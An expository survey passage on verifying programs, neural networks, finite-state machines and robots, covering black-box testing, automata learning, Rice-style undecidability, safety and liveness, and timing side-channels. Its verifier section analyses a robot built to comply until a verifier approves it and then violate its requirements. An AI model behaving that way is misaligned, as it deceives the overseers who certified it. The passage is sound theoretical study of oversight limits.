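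In 2017, one reason to doubt that such a refutation was possible was that it would also contradict a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That argument is weaker now, but the new 3-SAT algorithm does not by itself provide a fast method for circuits. Translating a circuit with n inputs and m gates into a 3-SAT formula produces about n + m variables, so if m is much larger than n, solving the formula could take longer than trying all $2^n$ inputs.

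Impagliazzo and colleagues also left open whether a weaker kind of obfuscation could settle the black-box hypothesis. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient examiner can tell which one a rewritten circuit came from. *Amplifying Randomized Encodings & Applications* (2025) shows that, under a standard assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, such an obfuscator cannot also hide the circuit's origin from examiners with unlimited computing power. This does not settle the hypothesis, which concerns only efficient examiners.

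### Neural networks

A feed-forward neural network passes its input through a fixed series of layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result, often max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose the weights are fractions, the arithmetic is exact, and we want to know whether any input with values between 0 and 1 makes the output reach 1.

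The question is decidable even though there are infinitely many such inputs. Each unit either outputs 0 or passes on its sum unchanged. If we fix which units output 0, the network's output depends linearly on its input, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input fits. A network with k units has at most $2^k$ cases to check.

The question is also NP-hard, because these networks can simulate circuits. If x and y are 0 or 1, then 1 − x computes NOT, max(0, x + y − 1) computes AND, and 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) computes OR. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, for each input x we subtract the smaller of x and 1 − x from the final output, which takes only a few more units. The output then reaches 1 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and the circuit outputs 1. The question is also in NP, because a list of which units output 0 serves as a certificate.

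Proving that a network's output never reaches some dangerous level is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as proving that a circuit never outputs 1. The result covers networks of every size and with any weights, so a particular trained network may be much easier to check.

*AI and Intro Theory* compares neural networks to the programs in Rice's theorem, because for the most part we can learn how they work only by looking at their inputs and outputs. The comparison is loose for feed-forward networks, because Rice's theorem does not apply to them and a question like the one above can be decided from the weights, although this may take a lot of computation.

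Rice's theorem holds for the recurrent networks that Dantsin and Wolpert define, so every non-trivial extensional property of these networks is undecidable. Their model has infinitely many registers, each of which can hold a whole number of any size. It calculates with exact fractions, and a network may run forever.

The model also includes the instructions of an abacus machine, which can add 1 to a register, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another instruction. These instructions are enough to compute every computable function. In the proof, the network uses them to run an arbitrary program, so the result does not depend on the operations that make it a neural network. The result therefore doesn't show that undecidability arises from the weights of a trained network.

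On a real computer, a recurrent network has a fixed amount of memory and limited precision. A network with 1,000 units that stores each unit's value in 32 bits has at most $2^{32{,}000}$ combinations of values, a number with 9,633 digits. If the network keeps applying the same rule to these values without new input, it must eventually halt or repeat itself.

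## Systems whose answers depend on earlier inputs

A system with lasting memory can give different outputs to the same input. Suppose a device with one button answers "yes" to each of the first 1,000 presses and "no" to every later press. No function from the current input to an output describes this device, because the same input produces both answers.

The interaction history determines the answer. The device's behaviour is a function that takes a sequence of presses and returns the latest answer, which is "yes" for up to 1,000 presses and "no" for more. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) notes that a function from input sequences to the last output completely characterises a deterministic machine. The function doesn't need the earlier outputs as input, because the earlier inputs determine them.

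We can treat the whole sequence as one long input to a program, so the earlier results still apply. For arbitrary programs, for example, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether a system will ever answer "no". (Properties of behaviour that never ends are the subject of the next section.)

### Finite-state transducers

The button device only needs to count presses up to 1,000, so it has 1,001 states, numbered 0 to 1,000. Each press adds 1 to the state until it reaches 1,000, and the device answers "no" only in state 1,000.

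This makes the button device a finite-state transducer, a machine with finitely many states, inputs and outputs. In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis define such a machine by two functions, δ and λ. A machine in state s that receives input a moves to state δ(s, a) and outputs λ(s, a). For the button device, δ(s, press) is the smaller of s + 1 and 1,000.

Two states are equivalent if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. Two transducers are observationally equivalent if their initial states are equivalent. This definition also applies to systems with infinitely many states. For example, a device that never stopped counting presses, but still switched to "no" after 1,000, would be observationally equivalent to ours.

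Merging equivalent states turns any transducer into the smallest one with the same behaviour. The button device has no equivalent states to merge. Suppose one copy has been pressed i times and another j times, where i is less than j and j is at most 1,000. If we press each another 1,001 − j times, the first copy's last answer is "yes" and the second copy's is "no".

We can decide whether two transducers are equivalent from their tables. We group all their states by their outputs on single inputs, then on sequences of two inputs, then on longer ones. Once adding an input splits none of the groups, longer sequences won't split them either. With N states in total there are at most N groups, so sequences of N − 1 inputs are always enough. The button device and a device that always answers "yes" have 1,002 states between them, so 1,001 presses are enough to tell them apart, and all of them are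 needed.

This takes polynomial time in the number of states, but b bits of memory allow $2^b$ states, so a program's text can be far shorter than its table. Lee and Yannakakis consider whether a machine with variables can ever reach a given point in its control flow. If the variables have finite ranges, this question is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With infinite ranges it is undecidable.

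### Moore's experiments

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what an examiner can learn about a transducer by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) discusses Moore's second theorem, which is that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, even one that uses several copies, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish them from the original.

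Suppose the original has n states, and let L be the length of the shortest test that is not the beginning of a longer one. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) shows that some machine with (L + 1)n states passes every test but is not equivalent to the original. If the original always answers "yes" and the only test is 1,000 presses, this gives 1,001 states, the size of our button device.

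A finite experiment can establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but never a maximum. If a one-button device answers "yes" 1,000 times and then "no", it has at least 1,001 states. With fewer, it would have returned to an earlier state before the "no" and kept repeating its earlier "yes" answers. But it might have a million states and change its answer again later.

Identification becomes possible if the examiner knows a limit on the number of states. Suppose a box has at most n states, with p possible inputs and q possible outputs. If it has fewer than n states, we can add unused ones to its table. The table then has np entries, each with n choices for the next state and q for the output, so there are $(nq)^{np}$ possible tables. With five states, two inputs and two outputs, that is $10^{10}$ tables. The box could be in any of its five states, so the examiner starts with $5 \times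 10^{10}$ candidates.

The examiner then picks two candidates that predict different outputs for some input sequence. By the argument about groups of states, a sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs, here nine, can separate them. The examiner applies it to the box, crosses off every candidate that predicted the wrong outputs, and works out the new state of each of the others. Each repetition removes at least one candidate, so after fewer than $4.5 \times 10^{11}$ inputs, all the remaining candidates predict the same future outputs for any inputs.

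This procedure needs only one run of one box, but it reveals only how the box will behave from then on. To recover the whole machine, the examiner also needs to know that it is strongly connected, meaning that every state can be reached from every other by some input sequence. The button device is not strongly connected, so an examiner who first gets it after 1,000 presses will only ever see "no". The argument also depends on the box's table staying the same during the experiment.

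Hardware is finite, so there is always some upper limit on the number of states. Peleska (2008) points out that this limit is far too large to be useful in practice for testing equivalence. For the one-gigabyte computer in the previous section, it would be at least $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

### The combination lock

For many machines, a better procedure than the one above would need far fewer inputs, but for some machines every procedure is slow. Yannakakis (2006), in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, gives the example of a combination lock, which he credits to Moore.

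Suppose a lock has ten digit keys and a light that comes on whenever the last four digits pressed are the right combination. It needs only five states, for zero to four correct digits so far, with the light on only in the last state. There are $10^4$ possible combinations, and while the light stays off, each press after the third rules out at most one of them, so an examiner can need 10,003 presses. That many is always enough, because a de Bruijn sequence fits every four-digit string into a run of that length. At one press per second, the run takes under three hours.

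A lock with n states and d keys has $d^{n-1}$ combinations. With 13 states and ten keys there are $10^{12}$, and trying them all at one press per second would take about 32,000 years. Someone who has the lock's table can find the combination immediately by following the path to the state where the light is on.

Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help, just as it doesn't help a black-box examiner find the only input on which a circuit outputs 1. Angluin (1988) proves this for a hidden string of bits in *Queries and Concept Learning* by imagining an opponent who hasn't yet chosen the string. The opponent answers "no" to every guess as long as another string remains possible, so each guess rules out only one string.

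### Testing against a specification

Often the examiner already has a specification, a transducer with n states, and only wants to know whether a box is equivalent to it. This is much easier than identifying an unknown box if the box has no more states than the specification and the examiner can reliably reset it to its initial state. M. P. Vasilevskii found a method for this in 1973, as did Chow (1978) in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, and testers now call it the W-method.

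The test uses two sets of input sequences, P and W. The sequences in P reach every state of the specification and apply every input from each state. For any two states, at least one sequence in W produces different outputs. The examiner resets the box, applies a sequence from P followed by one from W, and repeats this for every pair.

For example, suppose the specification is a light switch with one button, whose outputs alternate between "on" and "off". W needs only one press, and P contains the sequences of zero, one and two presses, so the longest test is three presses. If a box with at most two states outputs "on, off, on", its first two states must be different because their outputs differ. Its third state outputs "on", so it must be the first state again, and the box will alternate forever. A box with three states could pass the same test and then stay on.

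In the general proof, the responses to W likewise show that the box has at least n states. It has no more than n, so each state matches one in the specification, and the remaining tests check that every input leads to the right next state. According to Lee and Yannakakis, the total number of inputs is at most proportional to $pn^3$, and Vasilevskii proved that some specifications need this many, up to a constant factor.

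Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on three real designs, assuming no extra states. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, averaging four inputs each, which revealed eight errors. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests, which revealed a subtle error that a tester could miss even after trying every transition. The third design, from telephone switching, needed 135 tests, but Chow carefully checked only a few of them and found no errors.

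If the box may have e more states than the specification, the examiner also has to try every sequence of up to e inputs between the sequence from P and the one from W. For the light switch, allowing one extra state means adding a fourth press. With more possible inputs, the number of tests rises quickly. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives it as on the order of $n^2 p^{e+1}$ for n states and p inputs. Ignoring constant factors, ten states and ten inputs require 1,000 tests with no extra states and 100 million with five.

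No method can avoid this growth, because the extra states may form a combination lock. The box then follows the specification until someone enters the right sequence of inputs, after which it gives a wrong output.

### Learning with a teacher

An examiner who has no specification can try to build the table from the box's outputs. Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* does this with two kinds of query. In a membership query, the examiner requests the box's output on a particular input sequence. In an equivalence query, the examiner proposes a complete transducer, and a teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, an input sequence on which the transducer and the box differ.

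The learner keeps a list of histories and a list of continuations, and tests each history followed by each continuation. It puts two histories in the same state if they have given the same outputs on every continuation so far. When extending any listed history by any one input leads to a state the learner already has, the learner can fill in a table and propose it. A counterexample shows that the learner has grouped histories that belong in different states, so its next proposal has more states.

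For the button device, the learner first proposes a one-state device that always answers "yes". The teacher returns a sequence of at least 1,001 presses. The learner can then find all 1,001 states by comparing what happens after each part of this sequence.

If the smallest equivalent transducer has n states, the learner makes at most n equivalence queries. *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) gives the number of membership queries as $O(kn^2m)$, where k is the number of inputs and m is the length of the longest counterexample. A newer algorithm in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) needs only $O(kn^2 + n \log m)$, matching the best bound known at the time.

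For the lock with 13 states and ten keys, $kn^2$ is 1,690, far below the $10^{12}$ combinations an examiner may have to try. The difference arises because the teacher can be made to reveal the combination. If the learner proposes a lock whose light never comes on, every counterexample contains the combination. If the learner may propose only particular combinations, Angluin's opponent can still answer equivalence queries in a way that rules out only one combination at a time, because each wrong proposal can serve as its own counterexample.

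With no teacher to check proposals about a real black box, we can test each one on random input sequences instead. If a proposal is wrong on at least 1% of them, it passes 500 independent tests with probability at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Angluin explains that such testing makes the final proposal likely to be right about most sequences from the same random source. Passing the tests does not rule out a combination lock, since a lock that never opens and one with a 12-digit combination differ on only one in $10^{12}$ random 12-digit attempts.

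Another substitute is the W-method, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes as a common choice. As before, the examiner must know a limit on the number of states, and the amount of testing grows exponentially with the number of extra states.

### One run, resets and copies

L* and the W-method both start many tests from the same state, so they need a way to reset the system. Recent methods often need this too. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026), for example, assumes a reliable reset before every query and test.

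An examiner with a single run cannot go back to a state and try a different input, but can sometimes infer what would have happened. Lee and Yannakakis describe a method for doing this from Frederick Hennie's 1964 work. Suppose a box has at most three states, and the examiner applies the input a three times and sees 0 each time. Counting the present state, the box has gone through a sequence of four states, so at least two of them were the same. Because the input was always a, the present state must also be one of the earlier ones, and the box would output 0 if it received a again. The examiner can therefore apply a different input, b, and learn how the same state responds to both.

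Hennie's tests can be exponentially long. Lee and Yannakakis found a randomised method that, with high probability, produces a test of length $O(pn^3 + p'n^4 \log n)$, where p′ is the smaller of p and n. The method repeatedly takes the specification to a chosen state, then randomly checks either that state or one of the transitions out of it. It again assumes that the specification is strongly connected and that the box has no extra states.

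To learn a machine without resetting it, Rivest and Schapire's *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences* (1993) uses a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs show which state the machine ends in. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes how the learner runs n copies of Angluin's algorithm, one for each state in which the homing sequence might end. After each query, the learner applies the homing sequence again and uses the outputs to choose which copy makes the next query.

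This method still needs a teacher. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* presents an algorithm that learns without one when a random walk soon visits every state of the machine. This condition excludes combination locks, because random presses rarely reach the last state.

Even an examiner who has the complete program text may be unable to tell what state a system started in. Suppose a box stores two bits. One button outputs the first bit, another outputs the second, and either button then sets both bits to 0. Four more buttons each store a different pair of bits and output nothing. The machine is strongly connected, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, and any two states give different outputs on at least one of the reading buttons. But whichever button the examiner presses first erases at least one of the original bits before it has been read, and no later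 input can recover it.

The examiner cannot learn which two bits the box holds from the program text, which only describes what the box does with any two bits. Resetting both bits to 0 lets the examiner study the box from its initial state, but erases the bits it held before.

If the examiner can copy the box, including its memory, before pressing anything, they can read the first bit from one copy and the second from the other. The same approach works for any transducer with n states, none of them equivalent, whose table the examiner knows. Lee and Yannakakis note that the set W never needs more than n − 1 sequences, each with at most n − 1 inputs. An examiner with n − 1 copies can therefore apply a different sequence to each and work out the state they all started in.

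## Deciding properties of systems that never stop interacting

Robots and operating systems keep responding to inputs for as long as they run. Rice's theorem still applies when we take their whole history into account, because we can treat the history as one long input. A property is then extensional if observationally equivalent programs always share it.

However, the proof of Rice's theorem does not cover systems that always respond in time, because it uses a program that runs M on w before answering and may therefore never answer. Some non-trivial extensional properties of these systems are also decidable. For example, if there are finitely many possible inputs, we can find out whether the first answer is ever "no" by trying each input. A version of Rice's theorem for these systems therefore has to exclude properties like this one.

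### Robots that act in cycles

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved such a version. In their model, a robot repeats one cycle for ever. It reads its sensors, computes, and produces an output, which may be to do nothing. There are finitely many possible inputs and outputs. Each cycle takes at most a fixed number of instructions, but the robot's stored data can grow from one cycle to the next. A run of the robot is an infinite stream

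$$(s_0,b_0)(s_1,b_1)(s_2,b_2)\dots$$

where $s_i$ is the input in cycle i and $b_i$ is the output. A robot has a property P if all its possible runs satisfy P, so a single bad run is enough for it to lack P. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call P regular if it meets two conditions:

1. If a stream violates P, it still does so when we put any finite period of idling in front of it.
2. If a stream of endless idling violates P, it still does so when we put any finite period of activity in front of it.

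Their first theorem is that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial regular property from a robot's program.

For any Turing machine M and input w, the proof builds a robot that simulates M on w in the background, a few steps per cycle. Suppose first that robots that always idle have P. Since P is non-trivial, some robot N lacks it. The new robot idles during the simulation and, if M halts, starts behaving like a freshly started N.

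If M never halts on w, the new robot idles forever and so has P. If M halts, each run of the new robot is a period of idling followed by a run of N. At least one run of N violates P, and by condition 1 that run still violates P when idling comes first. This assumes that the inputs that make N violate P can still arrive after the idling. The new robot therefore has P exactly when M never halts on w.

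If robots that always idle lack P, we start from a robot that has P. The new robot behaves like the original while it simulates M in the background, and idles for ever if M halts. In that case, Condition 2 ensures that the new robot lacks P despite its earlier activity. So the new robot again has P exactly when M never halts.

An algorithm that decided P would therefore decide the halting problem. The proof also shows that P is not semi-decidable, because no algorithm can semi-decide whether M runs for ever.

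*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, an earlier report by the same researchers (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021), includes a program of this kind. The program simulates 100 steps of the Turing machine in each cycle and switches to a second set of actions if the machine halts.

### Which properties are regular

A stream violates the property "never does X", where X is some action other than idling, if it contains X. Adding actions to the front of the stream cannot remove X, so condition 1 holds. Endless idling never violates the property, so condition 2 holds. The property is regular, and no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether the robot will ever do X.

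The property "eventually answers" is not regular. A robot that idles forever violates it, but if we add an answer before the idling, the whole stream satisfies it. This breaks condition 2, so the theorem does not apply.

Deciding whether a robot eventually answers is still impossible in general, since we can build one that idles until M halts and then answers. But unlike the regular properties, this one is semi-decidable. If a robot eventually answers whatever inputs it receives, then there is a number n such that it always answers within n cycles. Without such an n, there would be input sequences of every length that get no answer. Since there are finitely many inputs, infinitely many of these sequences would start with the same input, infinitely many of those would have the same second input, and so on, which would give an endless sequence with no answer. An algorithm can therefore test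 all input sequences of length 1, then length 2 and so on, until it finds a length at which every sequence gets an answer.

The property becomes regular if we change it slightly to require that the robot answer infinitely often. A stream that violates this requirement contains only finitely many answers, and adding finitely many more at the start still leaves a finite number. "Answers every request" is regular for a similar reason. A request that never gets an answer stays unanswered whatever came before it.

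Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say that acting ethically and acting legally are "easily seen to be regular". This is less clear for rules that depend on the past. Suppose a medical robot may operate only on patients who have consented. A run in which it operates without consent is illegal. But if we add an idle period at the start, during which the patient consents, the longer run may be legal, which breaks condition 1. The proof still works, because it needs only one bad run, and we can choose an idle period in which nobody consents.

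### Robots with finite memory

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann point out that their proof requires unlimited memory, because the simulation of M may need more and more of it. A robot with a finite-state controller therefore cannot run the simulation itself. The 2022 theorem also covers robots that send the simulation to an outside computer, but that computer must have unlimited memory.

Without such help, many regular properties can be decided from the controller's table. To check "never does X", we find all the states the robot can reach and see whether it does X in any of them. To check "answers infinitely often", we look for a reachable loop of states in which the robot gives no answer. If there is one, the right inputs can keep the robot in it forever. Otherwise, a robot with n states must answer at least once in every n cycles, because n cycles without an answer would return it to an earlier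 state and complete such a loop.

More generally, the question is decidable for every property that a finite automaton on infinite streams can define, although the table may be far too large to check in practice.

### Verifiers that the robot can observe

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's second theorem is about a verifier that can read the robot's program and also test it. The verifier chooses inputs, watches the outputs for a finite time, then decides whether the robot has P. By the theorem, if P is a non-trivial regular property, every such verifier, even one that no algorithm could carry out, is wrong about some robot.

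The proof is a diagonal argument like the one for the halting problem, except that the robot receives the verdict on itself from the verifier instead of computing it. We build a robot that behaves as P requires until a verifier outputs yes, and then violates P. If the verifier outputs yes in any session, the robot then violates P, so the verdict was wrong. If the verifier outputs no in every session, the robot never switches and therefore has P, so the verdict was again wrong.

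This robot must be able to detect when the verifier has stopped and what it decided. If the verifier reads the program without connecting to the robot, or keeps the verdict secret, the robot has nothing to react to. But the verdict may be hard to keep secret. If only robots that pass the test are put to work, a robot that starts work can infer that it has passed.

The proof doesn't need unlimited memory, so the theorem applies even to finite-state robots. This is compatible with the methods above for deciding their properties, because the two treat the verifier's verdict differently. Suppose a robot has two states, and is polite until it receives the signal "passed" and rude afterwards. Someone who reads its table and treats the signal as an ordinary input will correctly conclude that some inputs make the robot rude. But in the theorem, the signal comes only from a verifier that has said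 yes. If the verifier says no, the robot stays polite for ever, so the "no" counts as a mistake. A buyer would probably still want the verifier to reject this robot.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also require the verifier to give the same verdict on a robot in every session, whichever inputs the verifier chooses, a requirement they call "quite strong". A verifier that is always right meets it automatically, because whether a robot has P in all its runs does not depend on the session. But the requirement excludes most ordinary testing, where one session may reveal a fault that another misses. A tester who says "no" after seeing a violation and "no fault found yet" otherwise is never wrong, and the theorem does not rule out such a tester.

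The 2021 report uses a similar argument for robots with limited memory. Suppose a module can predict, from the programs and current states of two robots, whether the first is about to send the second an ethical message. We can program a robot to use the module to predict what a robot like the one it is addressing would send in its place, then send the opposite kind of message. When this robot meets a copy of itself, the module's prediction is wrong. The argument requires the robot to have enough memory and time to use the module, so it does not rule out a module too large for any robot to run.

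Both papers conclude that an "ethical governor", a component that stops a robot from acting unethically while it runs, cannot be reliable. Their theorems don't prove this. A filter that sees each output before it takes effect, and replaces X with idling, ensures that no robot ever does X, without having to predict which robots would have done so. Recognising an unethical action once the robot has chosen it may be difficult, but neither theorem shows that it is impossible.

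### What a finite run can show

A filter can enforce "never does X" because a robot breaks this rule at a definite moment, but there is no such moment for "eventually answers". Computer scientists call the first a safety property and the second a liveness property. *Defining Safety and Liveness* (2020) describes a safety property as the requirement that a "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property as the requirement that a "good thing" eventually happens.

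Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining liveness*, made the idea of liveness precise. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some infinite continuation that satisfies P. The lecture slides by Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, write this as

$$\forall \sigma \in \Sigma^* \;\; \exists \rho \in \Sigma^\omega : \; \sigma \cdot \rho \in P,$$

where $\Sigma^*$ is the set of finite sequences and $\Sigma^\omega$ the set of infinite ones. P is a safety property if every stream that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.

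A finite run can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property. A robot that has been silent for a million cycles may still answer in the next one. But if an examiner knows that the robot has at most n states, n cycles of silence show that some sequence of inputs would keep it silent for ever.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given P, let S contain every stream whose finite beginnings can all be continued to satisfy P. S is a safety property, because any stream outside S has a beginning that cannot be continued to satisfy P, and no stream with that beginning is in S. Let L contain every stream that satisfies P or is outside S. L is a liveness property, because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning can be continued to satisfy P, that continuation is in L. If it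 cannot, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. The streams in both S and L are exactly those that satisfy P.

For example, the requirement that a robot answer every question correctly combines the safety property of never giving a wrong answer with the liveness property of answering every question. A robot that never says anything has the first property but not the second. Testing can reveal a wrong answer, but it cannot show that an answer will never come.

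Safety properties can be regular or non-regular, and so can liveness properties. The table gives an example of each combination, for robots with unlimited memory that may receive any sequence of inputs. X is again an action other than idling.

| Property | Kind | Regular? | Semi-decidable from the program? | Negation semi-decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first output is not X | Safety | No | Yes | Yes |
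| Never does X | Safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answers at least once | Liveness | No | Yes | No |
| Answers infinitely often | Liveness | Yes | No | No |

For the second property, an algorithm can search through all finite input sequences for one that makes the robot do X. For the last property, we can adapt Spector's construction for polynomial time by building a robot that answers each time a run of e halts. This robot answers infinitely often exactly when e halts on every input.

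### Is interaction more powerful than computation?

Some computer scientists have argued that interacting systems can do more than any algorithm. Wegner (1997) pointed out that a Turing machine receives all its input before it starts, whereas an "interaction machine" can receive more while it runs. He argued that no Turing machine can reproduce an interaction machine's behaviour, because a finite tape cannot hold an input stream that someone else can always extend. He thought even a machine that only repeats its inputs has richer behaviour than a Turing machine. He compared it to someone who can't play chess but plays two masters at once, copying each master's moves to the other board, and so wins a game if either master loses.

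Goldin, Smolka and Wegner gave a more exact model in 2001, the persistent Turing machine. For each input in turn, it carries out an ordinary computation and writes an output. Its working tape keeps its contents from one computation to the next. One example first outputs 1, then answers each later input with the first bit of the previous input, so the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1 produce the outputs 1, 1, 0, 0.

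They proved that persistent machines can produce behaviour that "amnesic" machines, which erase the working tape after each output, cannot. The persistent machine in the example above answers the first 0 with 1 and the second with 0. An amnesic machine treats every input as if it were the first, so if it can answer the second 0 with 0, it can also answer the first 0 with 0, which the persistent machine never does.

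This result compares machines that keep their working tape between inputs with machines that do not. It does not show that persistent machines can compute more than an ordinary program that receives the whole input history, because such a program can carry out the same computations in order, keeping the working tape, and output the last answer. Goldin and colleagues object to a similar proposal, in which a machine receives the endless input stream in advance, because later inputs may not exist yet. That objection does not apply here, because the history function needs only the finitely many inputs received so far.

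Their paper also shows that machines that make arbitrary choices can have the same finite behaviour but different infinite behaviour. One machine picks a whole number, outputs 1 that many times and then outputs 0 for ever. Another can do the same, but can also output 1 for ever. Both machines can produce the same finite sequences of outputs, so no finite number of tests could tell them apart. Yet only the first is certain to output 0 eventually, which is a liveness property.

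Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, replied that Wegner was using "computability" in a non-classical sense. Lance Fortnow, in his blog post *Principles of Problem Solving* (2006), accepts that a one-tape Turing machine does not model interaction, but notes that it does not model random-access memory or multiple processors either, though it can simulate all of them. Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, compares Wegner's argument to the complaint that Turing machines can't toast bread. We can connect the machine to a communication device to let it communicate, just as we would connect it to a toaster to toast bread.

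Goldin answered in the comments on Fortnow's post. Some critics called the work wrong and others called it trivial, and she asked how it could be both. Another commenter replied that the mathematical result, that a standard Turing machine needs a small change before it can interact, was trivial, while the conclusion that the Church–Turing thesis is false was wrong. (The thesis states that Turing machines can carry out every effective computation.)

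Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) argue in *Are there new models of computation* that a successful challenge to the Church-Turing thesis must at least make some semi-decidable problem decidable, using a machine that someone could physically build. Persistent Turing machines do not do this, because an ordinary program can reproduce each of their outputs. An interacting machine could solve the halting problem if its environment supplied the answers, but the environment would then be doing something no algorithm can do.

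Models of interaction are still worth studying separately. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind* argues that formal systems that can compute the same things can differ in how expressive they are. Vijay D'Silva, commenting on Aaronson's post, similarly wrote that Turing machines can simulate every model of interaction, but the details of the encoding hide most of what researchers want to study.

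## What the physical machine adds to the program

When we describe a system as a program, we leave out the machine that runs it. The program text determines the function the program computes and other properties, such as the number of steps in each run. But it does not determine how many seconds a step takes, how much energy the run uses, how much heat it gives off, where it happens, or how it affects things nearby. These depend on the realisation, the physical system that runs the program.

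The same sorting program can run on a phone and on a server with identical steps and outputs, but the two runs can use different amounts of energy and give off different amounts of heat. Physics requires at least about 3 × $10^{-21}$ joules to erase a bit at room temperature. Real computers use far more, and how much more depends on the hardware.

Engineers design digital computers so that such differences do not affect the outputs, but in some devices they do. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) describes chips that Adrian Thompson configured in the 1990s with a search method modelled on evolution. Some configurations depended on where components lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. A complete list of such a chip's settings would not be enough to determine what function it computes.

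### What a clock can reveal

Physical traces of a run can contain information that is absent from the outputs. Suppose a machine stores a secret whole number x, its key. Given a number y, it returns the remainder when $y^x$ is divided by 7. To compute this, it starts with 1 and reads the binary digits of x from left to right. If a digit is 1, it multiplies its current number by y; if the digit is 0, it skips this step. Before moving to the next digit, it squares the current number.

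The keys 8 and 14 give the same output for every y. If 7 does not divide y, then $y^6$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, so $y^8$ and $y^{14}$ leave the same remainder as $y^2$. If 7 divides y, both remainders are 0. For y = 3, the powers are 6,561 and 4,782,969, and both leave remainder 2.

In binary, 8 is 1000 and 14 is 1110. Both keys require three squarings, but 8 requires one multiplication by y and 14 requires three. If each operation takes a microsecond, the runs take four and six microseconds. A single timing therefore shows which of the two keys the machine contains, which no series of inputs and outputs could do. Someone with the program text could read the key directly, so timing is useful only to a black-box examiner.

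In this example, the total time reveals only how many 1s the key contains. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed how to recover an entire key, using the slight differences in how long real multiplications take for different numbers. An attacker who knows the first few digits of the key can calculate, for each input y, which number the machine holds when it reaches the next digit, and so how long multiplying that number by y would take. If runs tend to take longer when this multiplication would be slow, the machine is probably doing it, and the digit is 1. Otherwise, the digit is probably 0. The attacker then uses the same timings to find the next digit.

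Kocher tested this on a 120-MHz Pentium computer, where a multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation of only 12 microseconds. With 250 timings, the method ranked the correct guess above an incorrect one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or about 88%. Another operation took 42.1 microseconds on average when the input was below a secret prime number and 73.9 when it was above, so an attacker could try different inputs to narrow the range containing the prime.

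Making every run take the same time is hard because compilers and memory caches introduce unexpected variations. Even if a timer holds back each answer until a set moment, a change in power use may reveal when the calculation finished. Random delays help only by forcing the attacker to take more measurements, about 10 million instead of 1,000 in Kocher's example.

Kocher recommends disguising each input with a secret random number and correcting the output, so that the attacker no longer knows which numbers the machine is multiplying. The machine computes the same function, but its timings reveal much less about the key.

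### A program, a body and an environment

What a program does in the world also depends on its sensors, its effectors (the parts that act on the surroundings) and its environment. Suppose a wheeled robot has a sensor on each side that gives a higher reading when something is near. Its program turns right if the left reading is higher and left if the right reading is higher, so the robot turns away from obstacles. If we swap the two sensor cables, the same program steers the robot towards obstacles. Even with the cables in their original positions, the robot may drive into a clean glass door if its sensors work by reflected light.

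The effect of running a program can also depend on the machine's speed. Suppose a robot moves at one metre per second and detects a wall half a metre ahead. If its computer responds in a tenth of a second, the robot travels ten centimetres before it starts to turn. A computer ten times slower would carry out the same steps and produce the same output, but the robot would hit the wall first.

"Avoids obstacles" is therefore a property of a program, a body and an environment together, because the program determines the output after each interaction history, and the body and environment determine the next input.

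If we fix the body and environment, we can treat "avoids obstacles" as a property of the program. This property is extensional if and only if response times make no difference to it, in which case the previous section's results about interacting systems may apply.

### Bennett's argument against "computational dualism"

Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that the idea of intelligent software is flawed, because what software does depends on what interprets it. He calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes' view that mind and body are separate substances. If $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ its interpreter and $f_3$ the body and environment, the result is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. He concludes that claims about the performance of $f_1$ alone are subjective.

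Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be producing its observations. It gives more weight to shorter programs and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. How short a program is depends on the programming language. Bennett accepts that the choice of language hardly matters for predicting a fixed sequence, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant.

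The choice of language matters much more for an agent that acts, as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015. Suppose that, in AIXI's language, a very short program describes a world where opening a certain door ends all reward forever. AIXI may then never open the door, and so never learn that it is harmless. AIXI ranks highest on a standard measure of intelligence only if the measure uses the same language as AIXI.

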